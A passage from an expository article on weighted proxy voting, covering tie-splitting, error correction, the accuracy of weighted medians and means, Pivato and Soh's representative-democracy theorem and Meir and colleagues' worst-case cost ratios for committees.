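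Each person contributes exactly one unit, so the weights add up to the number of people.

Suppose 100 people have three representatives, P, Q and R. P is the closest for 36 people, Q for 30 and R for 20. Another 8 people are equally close to Q and R, and 6 are equally close to all three. The weights are:

- P: 36 + 6/3 = 38
- Q: 30 + 8/2 + 6/3 = 36
- R: 20 + 8/2 + 6/3 = 26

Giving every tie to whoever comes first in the alphabet would instead produce 42, 38 and 20, lowering R's weight. Tossing a coin for each tie gives the right weights on average but lets luck affect a particular decision. Revel and colleagues use probabilities similarly, so a person who suits two candidates equally well adds half a unit to each one's expected weight. Splitting ties equally makes that average the actual weight. If the two representatives then vote on opposite sides, the halves cancel out, which is reasonable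 when the person's answers don't show which side they would take.

### Finding and correcting errors

Outdated counts are the easiest fault to detect, because anyone can compare the weights with the latest population figures. In Schoharie County, the clerk to the board said that over 30 years had passed since the last calculation (Crisafulli, 2024, *County Weighted Votes To Be Adjusted*).

Weights only a decade old can change the outcome of a vote. The Warren County Board of Supervisors' *2021 Weighted Vote* (2021) used weights from 2011 and gave the five supervisors from Queensbury 85 votes each. The board's *2022 Weighted Vote* (2022) gave them 89 each, after the county reset its weights using the 2020 census. If those five had voted with the supervisors from Lake George and Horicon, they would have lost under the old weights, with 499 of 1,000 votes, and won under the new ones, with 520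 of 1,002.

The remedy is to set a date in the rules for recalculating the weights, so that the recalculation doesn't depend on members who would lose votes. New York's law makes this easy because it allows periodic adjustment of existing weights using current data, although it lets a local government restructure its legislature only once a decade.

Counting people twice is harder to spot. It can happen when students appear both at college and at their parents' address, or when an organisation adds up branch lists that share members. The National Research Council's *Once, Only Once, and in the Right Place* (2006) examines students, patients and prisoners as groups that are hard to place. Ties can also cause double counting. If organisers gave every tied representative a full unit in the example above, the weights would be 42 for P, 44 for Q and 34 for R. Q would overtake P, and the total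 would be 120 for a population of 100.

If the total exceeds the population, some people have been counted more than once. A total that matches the population can still be wrong, because omissions can offset duplicates. Organisers should match the lists by person and give each person one unit, split between their groups if they belong to several.

Assigning people to the representative whose views are closest to theirs counts someone as represented even if they disagree with every representative on most questions. The total doesn't show how many people are in this position, so organisers can record the distance between each person's views and their representative's. If the distance is large for many people, the best correction is to add a representative who shares their views.

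If that is impossible, organisers can leave those people's units unassigned and report how many there are. If the assigned weights split 60 to 28 with 12 units left over, the result stands however those 12 people would have voted. With a split of 48 to 40, the 12 could reverse it.

Distances can also depend on questions that are irrelevant to the proposal. Suppose a survey has seven questions on tax and three on policing. A woman agrees with P on all the tax questions but none of the policing ones, and with Q on all the policing questions but none of the tax ones. She is three disagreements away from P and seven from Q, so P gets her unit. If the proposal is about policing, P will probably cast it against her wishes. P gets her unit only because the survey has more questions on tax, and five versions of one tax question would have the same effect as five different ones.

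Organisers can detect this by holding back some questions about the coming decision, assigning people using the rest, and then checking how often each person's answers to the held-back questions match their representative's. For evenly divided yes-or-no questions, a match rate near 50 percent is no better than chance. Organisers can fix the problem by assigning people again for each subject, using questions about that subject and counting near-duplicates once. Major and Preminger's second vote similarly lets people choose a different representative for each issue.

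### Representatives who suit any population

It is sometimes possible to choose representatives' positions so that nobody can be far from one, whatever the population turns out to think. Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020), in *Representative Proxy Voting*, worked out how to do this when the options lie on a line from 0 to 1, such as budgets from the smallest to the largest. Each voter prefers the nearest option and gives their vote to the nearest proxy, who votes for the option nearest to the proxy's own position. A set of proxies is θ-representative if, for a voter anywhere on the line,

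|voter's favourite option − nearest proxy's favourite option| ≤ θ

where θ is the largest gap the organisers will accept.

Spacing the proxies evenly can fail. Suppose the options are at 0, 0.6 and 1, the proxies are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and θ is 0.5. A voter at 0.27 prefers the option at 0, but the nearest proxy, at 0.5, votes for the option at 0.6. These two options are 0.6 apart, which is more than θ. This happens because voters switch options at 0.3, halfway between the first two, but switch proxies at 0.25. Whenever two neighbouring options are more than θ apart, the switch between proxies must fall at the same point as the switch between options.

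The researchers' method sets these switching points first. It starts at the leftmost option and moves right until it reaches an option more than θ away, then puts a switching point halfway between that option and the one before it. It repeats this from the next option onwards, then places a proxy on the option on each side of every switching point. In the example, the only switching point is at 0.3, and two proxies at 0 and 0.6 succeed, although three evenly spaced proxies failed.

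The number of proxies needed depends on θ, not on the number of voters or options. For θ = 0.1, 18 proxies placed on options are always enough, and some sets of options require all 18. If proxies can be placed anywhere, 15 are enough, and some cases need at least 10.

The final decision also stays within θ of the direct vote if the voting rule picks an option that beats every other one head to head whenever one exists, and breaks ties consistently. This guarantee depends on weighting. If 70 of 100 voters are below 0.3 in the example, a direct vote picks the option at 0, and so do the two proxies with weights of 70 and 30, but the proxies would tie if their votes counted equally.

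Anshelevich and colleagues proved these results only for opinions that fit on one line. Their proofs also assign a voter exactly midway between two proxies to only one of them, so splitting that voter equally would need a separate check. In practice, organisers must find people who hold the calculated positions, and using the fewest proxies can require some whose views lie outside the range of options.

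## Weighting representatives whom people choose or resemble

Even when each representative's vote is weighted by the correct number of people, the decision can still be far from what the whole population wants. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies when the two will be close. In its model, only a few people from a large population vote, and everyone else's vote goes to the voter whose opinion is most similar to theirs.

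The main results concern opinions that lie on a line. Each member of a union, for example, might have a preferred level of pension saving on a scale from 0 to 10, while only a few members attend the meeting that sets it. Those who attend are the representatives, and each one's weight is the share of all members who are closer to that representative than to any other. The meeting combines the representatives' positions by taking either the median or the mean. The error is the distance between this result and the median or mean of the whole membership.

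Suppose the members' views range evenly from 0 to 10 and the representatives are at 1, 2, 3 and 8. The boundaries between their followers fall halfway between neighbouring representatives, at 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5.

| Representative's position | Followers' positions | Weight | Share of votes if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
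| 8 | 5.5 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

With equal votes the mean is (1 + 2 + 3 + 8)/4 = 3.5. With weights it is

0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.45 × 8 = 4.85

The true mean is 5, so weighting reduces the error from 1.5 to 0.15.

Weighting can give an outlier more influence. In the example, the representative at 8 is far from the other three but has the largest weight, because nobody else at the meeting comes from the upper half of the scale. Cohensius and colleagues offer the intuition that weighting helps because central opinions attract followers and outliers lose influence, but they warn that this can fail.

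The representatives in this model are a random sample, so larger groups already tend to have more of them, and weighting by group size would count size twice. Nearest-proxy weights avoid this because representatives with similar views share the same followers. These weights correct only for chance imbalances in the sample. In the example, three of the four representatives come from the lowest third of the scale, and weighting cuts their combined share of the vote from 75 to 55 percent. Cohensius and colleagues suggest that bodies chosen by lot could improve their decisions by weighting members' votes after the draw.

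### Why weighting never hurts the median

The weighted median is the position of the first representative, counting up from the lowest position, at which the running total of weights reaches half. In the example the running totals are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55, so the weighted median is 3. With equal votes the total reaches half at the second representative, whose position is 2. The population's median is 5, so weighting reduces the error from 3 to 2.

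The population's median is a natural target because it would also win a direct vote. If people prefer options closer to their own position, the median beats any lower option, since everyone at or above the median prefers it. By the same reasoning, it beats any higher option.

Cohensius and colleagues proved that the weighted median is always the representative closest to the population's median. Call the population's median x\* and the closest representative s\*. The first step is to show that nobody at or above x\* is closer to a representative below s\* than to s\* itself. There are two cases:

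- If s\* is at or below x\*, it lies between these people and every lower representative, so it is closer to them.
- If s\* is above x\*, every lower representative is below x\* and at least as far from it as s\* is. A person further up the line than x\* is further from those lower representatives, and s\* is still at least as close.

Everyone at or above x\* therefore adds to the weight of s\* or of a representative above it. These people make up half of the population, so s\* and the representatives above it have at least half of the weight. The same argument in the other direction shows that s\* and the representatives below it also have at least half, so s\* is the weighted median. If two representatives are equally close to x\*, one on each side, the rule picks the lower one, and the error is the same either way.

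The unweighted median is also the position of some representative, and no representative is closer to x\* than s\*. Weighting therefore never increases the error for any population or any set of representatives, so the result is useful for a panel chosen to cover every view as well as for a random one.

The guarantee depends on how one defines the median of an even number of positions. Cohensius and colleagues take the lower of the two middle positions, but many people take the point halfway between them. With representatives at 3 and 6 and a true median of 5, the weighted median is 6. That is closer to the true median than the lower position, 3, but farther from it than the halfway point, 4.5.

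Weights estimated from a survey can also pick the wrong representative. In the example, 55 percent of people are closer to 3 or a lower position than to 8. In a random survey of 100 people, fewer than half would be on that side about 13 percent of the time, and the weighted median would then be 8 instead of 3. With 1,000 people, the risk is below 0.1 percent. Such mistakes tend to add little error, because they are likely only when two representatives are almost equally close to the median. Here the error would rise from 2 to 3.

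### How much the median improves

Weighting also makes the error shrink faster as representatives are added. With equal votes, the average squared error of the median of a random sample of n representatives shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Cohensius and colleagues proved that with weights it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² for any symmetric population with some people near its median.

The weighted median is more accurate because it needs only one representative close to the population median. Suppose that each randomly drawn representative is within a small distance z of the population median with probability at least cz, where c depends on how many people are near that median. The probability that all n representatives are further away is then at most (1 − cz)ⁿ, which drops quickly once z is larger than about 1/n. So the closest representative is typically about 1/n away, and the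 weighted median's squared error is about 1/n². The unweighted median is typically about 1/√n away, because it needs the whole sample to balance around the population median.

When views are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average squared error of the weighted median is exactly 2/((n+1)(n+2)), where n is the number of representatives. When n is odd, the average squared error of the unweighted median is exactly 1/(n+2), which is (n+1)/2 times as large. With nine representatives, weighting therefore cuts the average squared error to a fifth.

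The 1/n² rate is a conjecture for asymmetric populations. Cohensius and colleagues simulated six populations, including skewed ones and one with most people near the two ends, and drew 1,000 samples for each number of representatives. The error fell at about the conjectured rate in all six.

### When weighting hurts the mean

The mean has no guarantee that holds for every set of representatives. In Cohensius and colleagues' counterexample, views range evenly from 0 to 1 and the representatives are at 1/4, 1/4 and 1. Their unweighted mean is 1/2, which is exactly right. The boundary between the two positions is at 5/8, so the pair at 1/4 share a weight of 5/8 and the third representative has 3/8. The weighted mean is

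(5/8) × (1/4) + (3/8) × 1 = 17/32

Weighting introduces an error of 1/32. The equal-vote result was right only because the two representatives at 1/4 happened to balance the one at 1.

The harm can be larger. Suppose people's views are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so their mean is 5, and nine representatives are at 5 and one is at 10. With equal votes, the representatives' mean is 5.5. The representative at 10 is closest for everyone above 7.5, a quarter of the population, so the weighted mean is 6.25. Weighting raises the error from 0.5 to 1.25 because it counts all those people as wanting 10, when their average position is 8.75.

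When views are evenly spread, the error in the mean comes only from people beyond the outermost representatives. Between two neighbouring representatives, half of the people count as lower than they are and half as higher, by the same distances, so their errors cancel. In the first example, the 10 percent of people below 1 count as 0.5 too high on average, and the 20 percent above 8 count as 1 too low on average. The error is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.15, which lowers the mean from 5 to 4.85.

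In general, let a be the share of the scale below the lowest representative and b the share above the highest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the error of the weighted mean is

a² − b²

The representatives in between don't affect the weighted mean. If the population is evenly spread, the weighted mean is therefore accurate for any panel with someone near each end of the scale, even if most members are bunched together and would pull an unweighted mean toward them.

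Cohensius and colleagues proved that weighting two representatives never makes the mean worse, whichever two they are, if the population is symmetric and has at least as many people near the centre as further out.

### The average gain for the mean

When representatives are sampled at random, weighting their votes makes the mean more accurate on average, though it can make it less accurate in a particular draw. If views are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean of n equally weighted votes has an average squared error of 1/(3n).

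The weighted figure follows from the formula above. The squared error is

(a² − b²)² = a⁴ − 2a²b² + b⁴

For n randomly drawn representatives, the average of a⁴ is 24/D and the average of a²b² is 4/D, where D = (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4). By symmetry b⁴ has the same average as a⁴. The average squared error is therefore (24 − 8 + 24)/D, or

40 / ((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4))

With one representative this equals 1/3, the same as for equal votes, because a single representative always has all the weight. With two it is 1/9, compared with 1/6 for equal votes. For large n it shrinks like 1/n⁴.

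Cohensius and colleagues' figures understate this gain. Their 2016 text gives the weighted error as about 8/n² in one place and 2/n² in another. Their 2017 conference version gives only 8/n², which comes from weights twice as large as they should be. Weighting helps small panels on average, but a reader who relied on 8/n² would conclude that it usually harms them, because 8/n² is larger than the unweighted error of 1/(3n) for any panel with fewer than 24 members.

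The table shows typical errors on the 0-to-10 scale for evenly spread views, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Representatives | Median, equal votes | Median, weighted | Mean, equal votes | Mean, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.89 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Five weighted representatives do better than nine with equal votes under either rule. The weighted mean does unusually well here because views are evenly spread, and only then do errors between neighbours cancel exactly. In other populations, one side of each gap has more people than the other, so some error remains even if the outermost representatives are at the very ends. Cohensius and colleagues simulated the mean for the same six populations as the median and found that weighting substantially improved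 on equal votes there too.

All of these results require that opinions can be placed along a single line. The evidence is mixed for votes on many separate yes-or-no questions, and Abramowitz and Mattei found no discernible benefit from proxy weights in their tests.

### Representatives who stay away

Cohensius and colleagues also considered a version in which potential representatives can choose whether to vote, rather than all voting as before. Each knows the others' positions, wants a result close to their own position, and abstains if voting would not change the result.

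Under the unweighted median, this can lead to a bad decision. With representatives at 1, 2, 3 and 8, the median is 2, the lower of the two middle positions. The representatives at 8, 1 and 3 can leave in that order without changing it, so only the one at 2 remains. The one at 1 then has a reason to return, because the median of 1 and 2 is 1. The representative at 2 no longer affects the result and leaves. The final decision is 1, which is 4 away from the population's median.

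Cohensius and colleagues proved that the only stable outcome is for the lowest representative to vote alone, whatever the population. The outcome falls to the lowest representative because ties are broken downwards, so a different tie-breaking rule would give a different outcome. The underlying problem is that most representatives have no reason to attend under a median rule.

With weights, this problem does not harm the result. The only stable outcome is for the representative closest to the population's median to vote alone, and the decision is the same as if everyone had attended. In the example, the representative at 3 stays. If the one at 8 joined, position 3 would still have 55 percent of the weight, so the decision would not change. But a meeting of one person has no discussion, so this outcome is good only for the vote itself.

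The mean gives people more reason to attend. With equal votes, anyone whose position differs from the current mean can pull it closer by voting, so the result is the same as with full attendance. With weights and evenly spread views, only the two outermost representatives take part, since those in between make no difference, and the result is again the same. In the example, weights of 0.45 for 1 and 0.55 for 8 give 4.85, as before. The conference version has a fourfold fall in the squared error at this point, but that comes from the same doubled weights.

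For other populations, the distribution of opinion affects which representatives vote. If most people are near a single peak and the representatives are reasonably balanced around it, there is a stable outcome in which every representative votes. If opinion has a dip in the middle, at most two representatives on each side of the mean keep voting. Cohensius and colleagues compare these up to four representatives to parties of the extreme left, centre-left, centre-right and extreme right.

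### Representatives who misstate their views

A representative who does attend might gain by claiming a false position. Suppose the representative at 8 claims to be at 6.9. That is 1.9 from the population's median, slightly closer than the representative at 3, so 6.9 becomes the weighted median. The representative at 8 much prefers 6.9 to 3.

*Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) proves that some representative can gain from a false claim exactly when there are representatives on both sides of the median but none at it. Bielous and Meir show in *Proxy Manipulation for Better Outcomes* that people who only delegate their votes cannot gain in this way under the median rule.

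A false claim by one representative changes the weighted median in their favour only if the claimed position is closer to the population's median than the current winner's. A successful false claim therefore reduces the error, in the example from 2 to 1.9. The representative at 3 could respond by claiming 3.2, which would reduce it further. This depends on representatives having to vote according to the position they claimed. If the representative at 8 could attract followers by claiming 6.9 and then vote for 8, the error would rise to 3.

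### A legislature weighted by free choice

In *Weighted representative democracy*, Pivato and Soh (2020) drop the requirement that opinions lie on a line. In their system, people can choose any member of the legislature as their representative, and the legislature decides yes-or-no questions by weighted majority vote. Pivato and Soh proved that in a very large electorate, the legislature's decision will almost certainly match the result of a referendum.

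*Approval Voting & Majority Judgment in Weighted Representative Democracy*, by Soh Voutsa (2020), who co-authored the theorem, describes the model in detail. Everyone first chooses one candidate, and the most popular candidates win a fixed number of seats. People who chose a losing candidate then choose again from the winners.

The weight of a representative is not simply the number of supporters. It is

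supporters × (2 × average agreement − 1)

where average agreement is the probability that a supporter and the representative will be on the same side of a future question. A representative with 1,000 supporters and 80 percent agreement has a weight of 600. On a typical question 800 of the supporters would vote the same way as the representative and 200 the other way, a net contribution of 600 votes.

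This adjustment can change the result. Suppose P has 55,000 supporters who agree with P 60 percent of the time, and Q has 45,000 who agree with Q 90 percent of the time. P votes yes and Q votes no. By headcount the proposal passes, 55,000 to 45,000. In a referendum, about 33,000 of P's supporters and 4,500 of Q's would vote yes, so the proposal would fail by 62,500 to 37,500. The adjusted weights are 11,000 for P and 36,000 for Q, so the proposal fails by 25,000, the same margin as in the referendum.

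These weights require an estimate of agreement. In a 2019 summary, Pivato and Soh described this part of the weight as the confidence that voters express in their representative's judgement. Soh Voutsa mentions two ways to estimate agreement: a procedure that gives people a reason to answer honestly, and a method based on surveys and forecasts.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each person has some probability of agreeing with each representative. These sets of probabilities vary from person to person like independent draws from the same distribution.
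- Nobody is equally likely to agree with two representatives, and everyone chooses the one they are most likely to agree with.
- A person's probability of agreeing with their representative is the same on every question. On any one question, whether one supporter agrees tells nothing about whether another supporter of the same representative does.
- In a large electorate, referendums are almost never close to a tie.

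The proof compares the two margins. Each supporter counts as +1 if they agree with their representative on a question and −1 if they disagree. The sum over a representative's supporters is the net number of votes they would add to the representative's side in a referendum. The representative's weight is the expected value of that sum.

The third assumption makes the supporters' disagreements independent, so they average out as they do in repeated coin tosses. With J supporters, the probability that the actual sum differs from the weight by more than δ per supporter is at most

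2 exp(−Jδ²/8)

This bound is a form of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. The bound approaches zero as J grows. Since the number of representatives is fixed, the legislature's margin per person is then almost certain to be very close to the referendum's. By the fourth assumption the referendum's margin is not close to zero, so both have the same winner.

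The electorate doesn't have to be enormous if the assumptions hold. With five representatives who each have at least 5,600 supporters, the bound puts the probability of a ten-point gap between the two margins below 1 percent. A referendum result of 55 to 45 has a margin of ten points, so the legislature would very rarely reach the opposite result on such a question.

The referendum in the theorem is also idealised. Soh Voutsa's standard is the decision people would make if they were well informed and had considered each question carefully. Weights based on agreement in a survey of quick opinions might differ.

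### Would one representative be enough?

Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, object that the theorem's assumptions about agreement are so strong that it holds even for a legislature with one member. Suppose the whole electorate has a single representative, with whom people agree 60 percent of the time on average. The third assumption then implies that, on each question, about 60 percent of a large electorate will agree with the representative. The representative will always be in the majority, so no others would be needed.

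Nobody's opinions work like that, and an average of 60 percent is more likely to hide large differences between questions. If 90 percent of people agreed with the representative on half of the questions and 30 percent on the other half, the average would still be 60 percent, but the representative would go against the majority half of the time.

The same problem arises with several representatives. Suppose P's supporters all agree with P on taxes and all disagree with P on policing. If 80 percent of the questions are about taxes and the rest are about policing, the supporters' average agreement with P is 80 percent. But on a policing question, P's weight counts toward the side that every supporter opposes. More supporters would not help, because disagreements average out only if they are independent. Separate weights for each subject would help here, since average agreement on policing would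 be zero and P's weight there would be negative.

The theorem still has some use despite the objection. The third assumption applies only to a representative's own supporters, who chose that person because they expected to agree. A wider choice of representatives should increase agreement and make it less likely that whole groups of supporters disagree at once. The theorem also identifies the right weights when disagreement is random, a case in which headcounts can fail, as the example with P and Q shows. But it gives no reason to think that real disagreement is random.

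Meir and colleagues avoid the problem in their own work by allowing any pattern of opinions and seeking guarantees that hold in the worst case. These guarantees are weaker because they only limit how much worse a small committee's decisions can be than those of a direct vote.

### More than two options

Majority rule can fail to pick a winner among several options, because each can lose to another. Pivato and Soh extended their theorem to rankings of options and to sets of logically connected questions. Soh Voutsa extended the theorem to two more rules.

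The first is approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. In the weighted version, an option's score is the total weight of the representatives who approve it. Whether to approve each option is a separate yes-or-no question, so the earlier proof applies to each one. If no two options are nearly tied in the electorate, the probability that the legislature picks the electorate's winner approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

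The second is majority judgment. People give each option a grade, such as Poor, Acceptable or Good, and the option with the highest median grade wins. In the weighted version, each grade counts as many times as the representative's weight. Suppose representatives with weights of 45, 35 and 20 grade a plan Good, Acceptable and Poor, respectively. Only 45 of the 100 votes are for Good or better, but 80 are for Acceptable or better, so the plan's median grade is Acceptable.

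Soh Voutsa turns each grade into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this plan at least Acceptable?" If the legislature and the electorate give the same answer to every such question, each option gets the same median grade from both. When several options share the highest median grade, the one with the largest margin on the question for that grade wins.

This works only if the agreement assumption holds for every option and grade. Soh Voutsa also assumes that no two options have nearly equal support at any grade. The proof further requires that the share of people who rate an option at or above a grade is not close to half. If 50.1 percent of people rate a plan Good or better, a tiny error in the weights could lower its grade to Acceptable.

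Soh Voutsa also points out that, under the extension, the most popular candidates could all come from the same party, and some people may like none of the winners or several of them. He suggests using approval voting to fill the seats as well. He leaves open whether the legislature would match the electorate under other voting rules, such as the Borda count, in which options earn points based on their place in each person's ranking.

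## When weighting makes the result worse

A representative's fixed weight counts in full on every question, even when the people they stand for disagree with them. This does little harm when opinions lie on one line, where weighting each representative by the number of people closest to them never makes the median worse. But when a body decides many separate yes-or-no questions, fixed weights can reverse every decision.

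Suppose five people have two representatives and face three questions. Representative Y votes yes on all three and representative N votes no.

| Person | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Closer representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | N |
| 2 | no | yes | no | N |
| 3 | yes | no | no | N |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | Y |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | Y |
| **Direct vote** | **yes, 3–2** | **yes, 3–2** | **yes, 3–2** | |

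The first three people each agree with N on two of the three questions, so N has a weight of 3 and Y has 2. N wins all three votes, although three of the five people want a yes on each question. This happens even though the weights are correct and each person is represented by whoever agrees with them more often. *Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024) uses the same answers to show that voters can elect a candidate who opposes the majority on every question. This is Anscombe's paradox, in which most people are on the losing side of most questions.

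*Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) explains that majorities on single questions can conflict with majorities on whole packages. In a single vote here, three noes would beat three yeses 3–2, so one could argue that N should win. But that vote ignores how much each person disagrees with the package. Under three noes, persons 1 to 3 each disagree with one decision and persons 4 and 5 each disagree with all three, which makes nine disagreements. Under three yeses there are only six.

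### Random committees with and without weights

Meir and colleagues judge committees by counting disagreements in this way. Their cost ratio is

(expected disagreements under the committee's decisions) / (disagreements under a direct vote on each question)

They take the highest ratio over every set of opinions people might have. A direct vote produces the fewest possible disagreements, so the ratio is never below 1. For N's three noes, the ratio is 9/6, or 1.5.

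Take a single question on which a share p of a large population is in the minority. A wrong decision leaves a share 1 − p of people disappointed instead of p, so the ratio is

1 + (chance of a wrong decision) × (1 − 2p)/p

If one random person decides, the chance of a wrong decision is p and the ratio is 2 − 2p, which approaches 2 when the minority is tiny. The person deciding is then rarely in the minority, but their decision disappoints almost everybody when they are.

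A random committee of three with equal votes decides wrongly if at least two members come from the minority, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). With nearest-proxy weights, it decides wrongly only if all three come from the minority, which has probability p³. If both sides have at least one member, everybody has a member who agrees with them, so each side's members have a combined weight equal to the number of people on that side.

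With a minority of 30 percent, equal votes give the wrong decision 21.6 percent of the time and have a cost ratio of 1.288. Weighted votes give the wrong decision 2.7 percent of the time and have a cost ratio of 1.036. The ratio for equal votes is highest, at 1.316, when the minority is about 22.6 percent. The ratio for weighted votes is highest, at about 1.037, when the minority is one third.

For equal votes, the worst ratio is the same for any number of questions. The committee decides each question separately, so a long list can't have a higher ratio than the worst question on it. For a committee of k members, Meir and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most

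1 + 3.639/√k

The bound is loose for small committees. It gives 1.79 for 21 members, while a direct calculation gives 1.09. But it correctly implies that the excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of members, so halving the excess takes about four times as many members. If each member's answers cost a fixed amount to collect, the best committee size grows as the two-thirds power of the population. A population 1,000 times as large then needs a committee 100 times as large.

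### Why more questions undo the benefit

Weights depend on people's answers to all the questions together, so the one-question result doesn't carry over to a longer list. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets of answers, and a large random committee will probably include someone with each set. Everyone then has a proxy who agrees with them completely, so the weighted vote matches the direct vote. Twenty questions allow more than a million sets of answers, so most people will disagree with even their closest member on something.

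Meir and colleagues proved that, for m independent questions that divide people in the same proportions, the weighted ratio is close to 1 if the committee is several times larger than (2m)ᵐ. That number is 216 for three questions and 100,000 for five. The proof doesn't cover smaller committees, though they may also do well.

They proved that when the number of questions is unlimited, the weighted ratio is at least 9/8 for any committee size. Their proof uses a population with two groups. Suppose 1,000 people answer a very long list of questions, and the "usual answer" to each question is the one the majority gives.

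- The scattered group has 750 people. Each gives the unusual answer on 10 percent of questions, and which questions these are varies independently from person to person.
- The united group has 250 people who answer everything identically. They all give the unusual answer on the same 9 percent of questions.

Two people disagree when exactly one of them gives the unusual answer, so two people in the scattered group disagree on 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18 percent, of questions. Someone in the scattered group and someone in the united group disagree on 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.90, or 17.2 percent. Everyone in the scattered group is therefore closer to the united group than to anyone else in their own group.

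If a random committee includes even one member of the united group, nearly all the weight goes to that member, because every scattered person outside the committee chooses them as a proxy. The chance that a committee of 21 has no such member is 0.75²¹, about 1 in 400, so the united group's answers almost always decide every question.

On the 9 percent of questions where the united group gives the unusual answer, 325 people want that answer and 675 don't. The weighted committee gets all of these questions wrong. A 21-member committee with equal votes gets fewer than 1 in 20 of them wrong, or about 0.4 percent of all questions. The cost ratio is about 1.32 with weights and 1.015 without.

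The general bound comes from making unusual answers very rare, with the united group's rate just below the scattered group's. If a scattered person gives the unusual answer at rate p, they disagree with the direct vote at rate p. They disagree with the united group at a rate of about 2p, because the two rarely give unusual answers on the same questions. When the united group decides, the united people have no disagreements and the scattered people have twice as many as under a direct vote. If the scattered group is a share α of the population, the cost ratio is then about 2α. The chance that the committee has no united member is αᵏ, and the ratio is at least 1 in that case. Altogether,

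cost ratio ≥ 2α(1 − αᵏ) + αᵏ

With α = 3/4, this gives a bound of 9/8 for one member. The bound rises for larger committees because they are more likely to include a united member. The table compares it with the worst cases for equal votes and for one weighted question.

| Committee members | Equal votes, any number of questions | Weighted, one question | Weighted, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
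| 3 | 1.316 | 1.037 | at least 1.29 |
| 9 | 1.15 | 1.0002 | at least 1.46 |
| 21 | 1.09 | 1.0000 | at least 1.50 |

Adding members therefore improves the worst case for equal votes but not for weighted votes. If the scattered group is larger than three quarters, the last column can approach 2 for very large committees, which is as bad as letting one random person decide.

### No rule based on distances does better

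Meir and colleagues proved that a more sophisticated weighting rule cannot improve on the random committee's worst case. This holds, for example, if people split their votes among several nearby members, or if organisers favour members whose views are close to everyone else's.

The theorem covers every rule that uses only the distances between people to choose k members and their voting method, provided the members decide each question separately. The distance between two people is the number of questions on which they disagree. For any such rule, some set of opinions gives a cost ratio at least as high as the worst ratio for a random committee with equal votes.

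The proof uses populations in which the distances between people give no reason to seat one person rather than another. For example, suppose five people answer ten questions, with a different pair in the minority on each question. Any two people then disagree on exactly six questions, so everyone is equally far from everyone else. A rule could still favour people by name, but for some assignment of opinions to names it would do no better than if the names were shuffled at random. The proof can therefore treat the committee as randomly chosen.

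The next step is to reverse everyone's answer to every question. The distances don't change, so the rule must choose members and count their votes in the same way, even though the majority is now on the opposite side of each question. Any method that favours one answer gains in one population but loses at least as much in the other. Simple majority voting does best on average across the two, so every other method does at least as badly as the random committee in one of them. Meir and colleagues then choose the minority size that is worst for the random committee.

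The theorem doesn't cover rules that use people's views on the question at hand. Abramowitz and Mattei's proposal lets people move their weight to a different member for each question. If they choose a member who agrees with them each time, the proposal falls outside the theorem, although Meir and colleagues describe their family of rules as including it. With weight moved this way, every question is a one-question case, so the ratio for three members is at most 1.037 however many questions there are. Every rule the theorem covers has a worst case of at least 1.316 in a large population.

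A random committee with equal votes also has practical advantages. Organisers can select it before anyone knows the questions, and nobody outside the committee can influence it by misreporting their views. Weights that depend on reported answers may give people a reason to lie.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A worst-case result helps someone who must choose a rule without knowing what people think, but it doesn't show how often the bad case occurs or which rule is better for a particular population. The two-group example requires a large group whose members depart from the majority independently and a smaller one whose members agree on everything. Real groups seldom fit either description neatly, although a disciplined party among many independent voters comes close.

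A rule with a poor guarantee can also work well. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) studied random panels that choose among several options. Their measure is also a cost ratio, but a person's cost is their distance from the chosen option. They proved that the panel size needed for a given average accuracy doesn't depend on population size and grows only with the logarithm of the number of options.

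One study compared a plain lottery with Fair Greedy Capture. For k seats, this method repeatedly finds the most tightly clustered 1/k of the population, picks one of these people at random and sets the rest aside. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and the members have equal votes. For any single panel of at least three members, the method guarantees a ratio of no more than 127, which seems too high to be of much use.

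On survey data, the average ratio for both methods approached 1 as the panels grew. The tests used 32,561 people from a 1994 US survey and 2,498 from a 2018 Austrian survey, with 500 panels of each size. Fair Greedy Capture did better on average than the plain lottery at nearly every panel size. Some individual lottery panels did badly, especially in the US data, where about 8.3 percent of people had identical recorded characteristics and some panels included too few of them.

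Fair Greedy Capture uses only distances, so Meir and colleagues' theorem implies that its worst case on yes-or-no questions can't be better than the plain lottery's. But it did better than the lottery on these data. The test is indirect, because Caragiannis and colleagues inferred distances from characteristics such as sex and education and used the survey participants' own positions as the options. Still, it suggests that organisers who know something about the population may do better to keep votes equal and improve how they select members.

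### When one representative decides everything

In the two-group example, the weight went to the people who agreed most often with the direct vote. Cohensius and colleagues found that this can happen without a united group. In their model, each person has a fixed probability of disagreeing with the majority on any question, independently of their other answers. Let a be that probability for an ordinary person and b for a representative. The chance that they disagree with each other is

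a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = a + b(1 − 2a)

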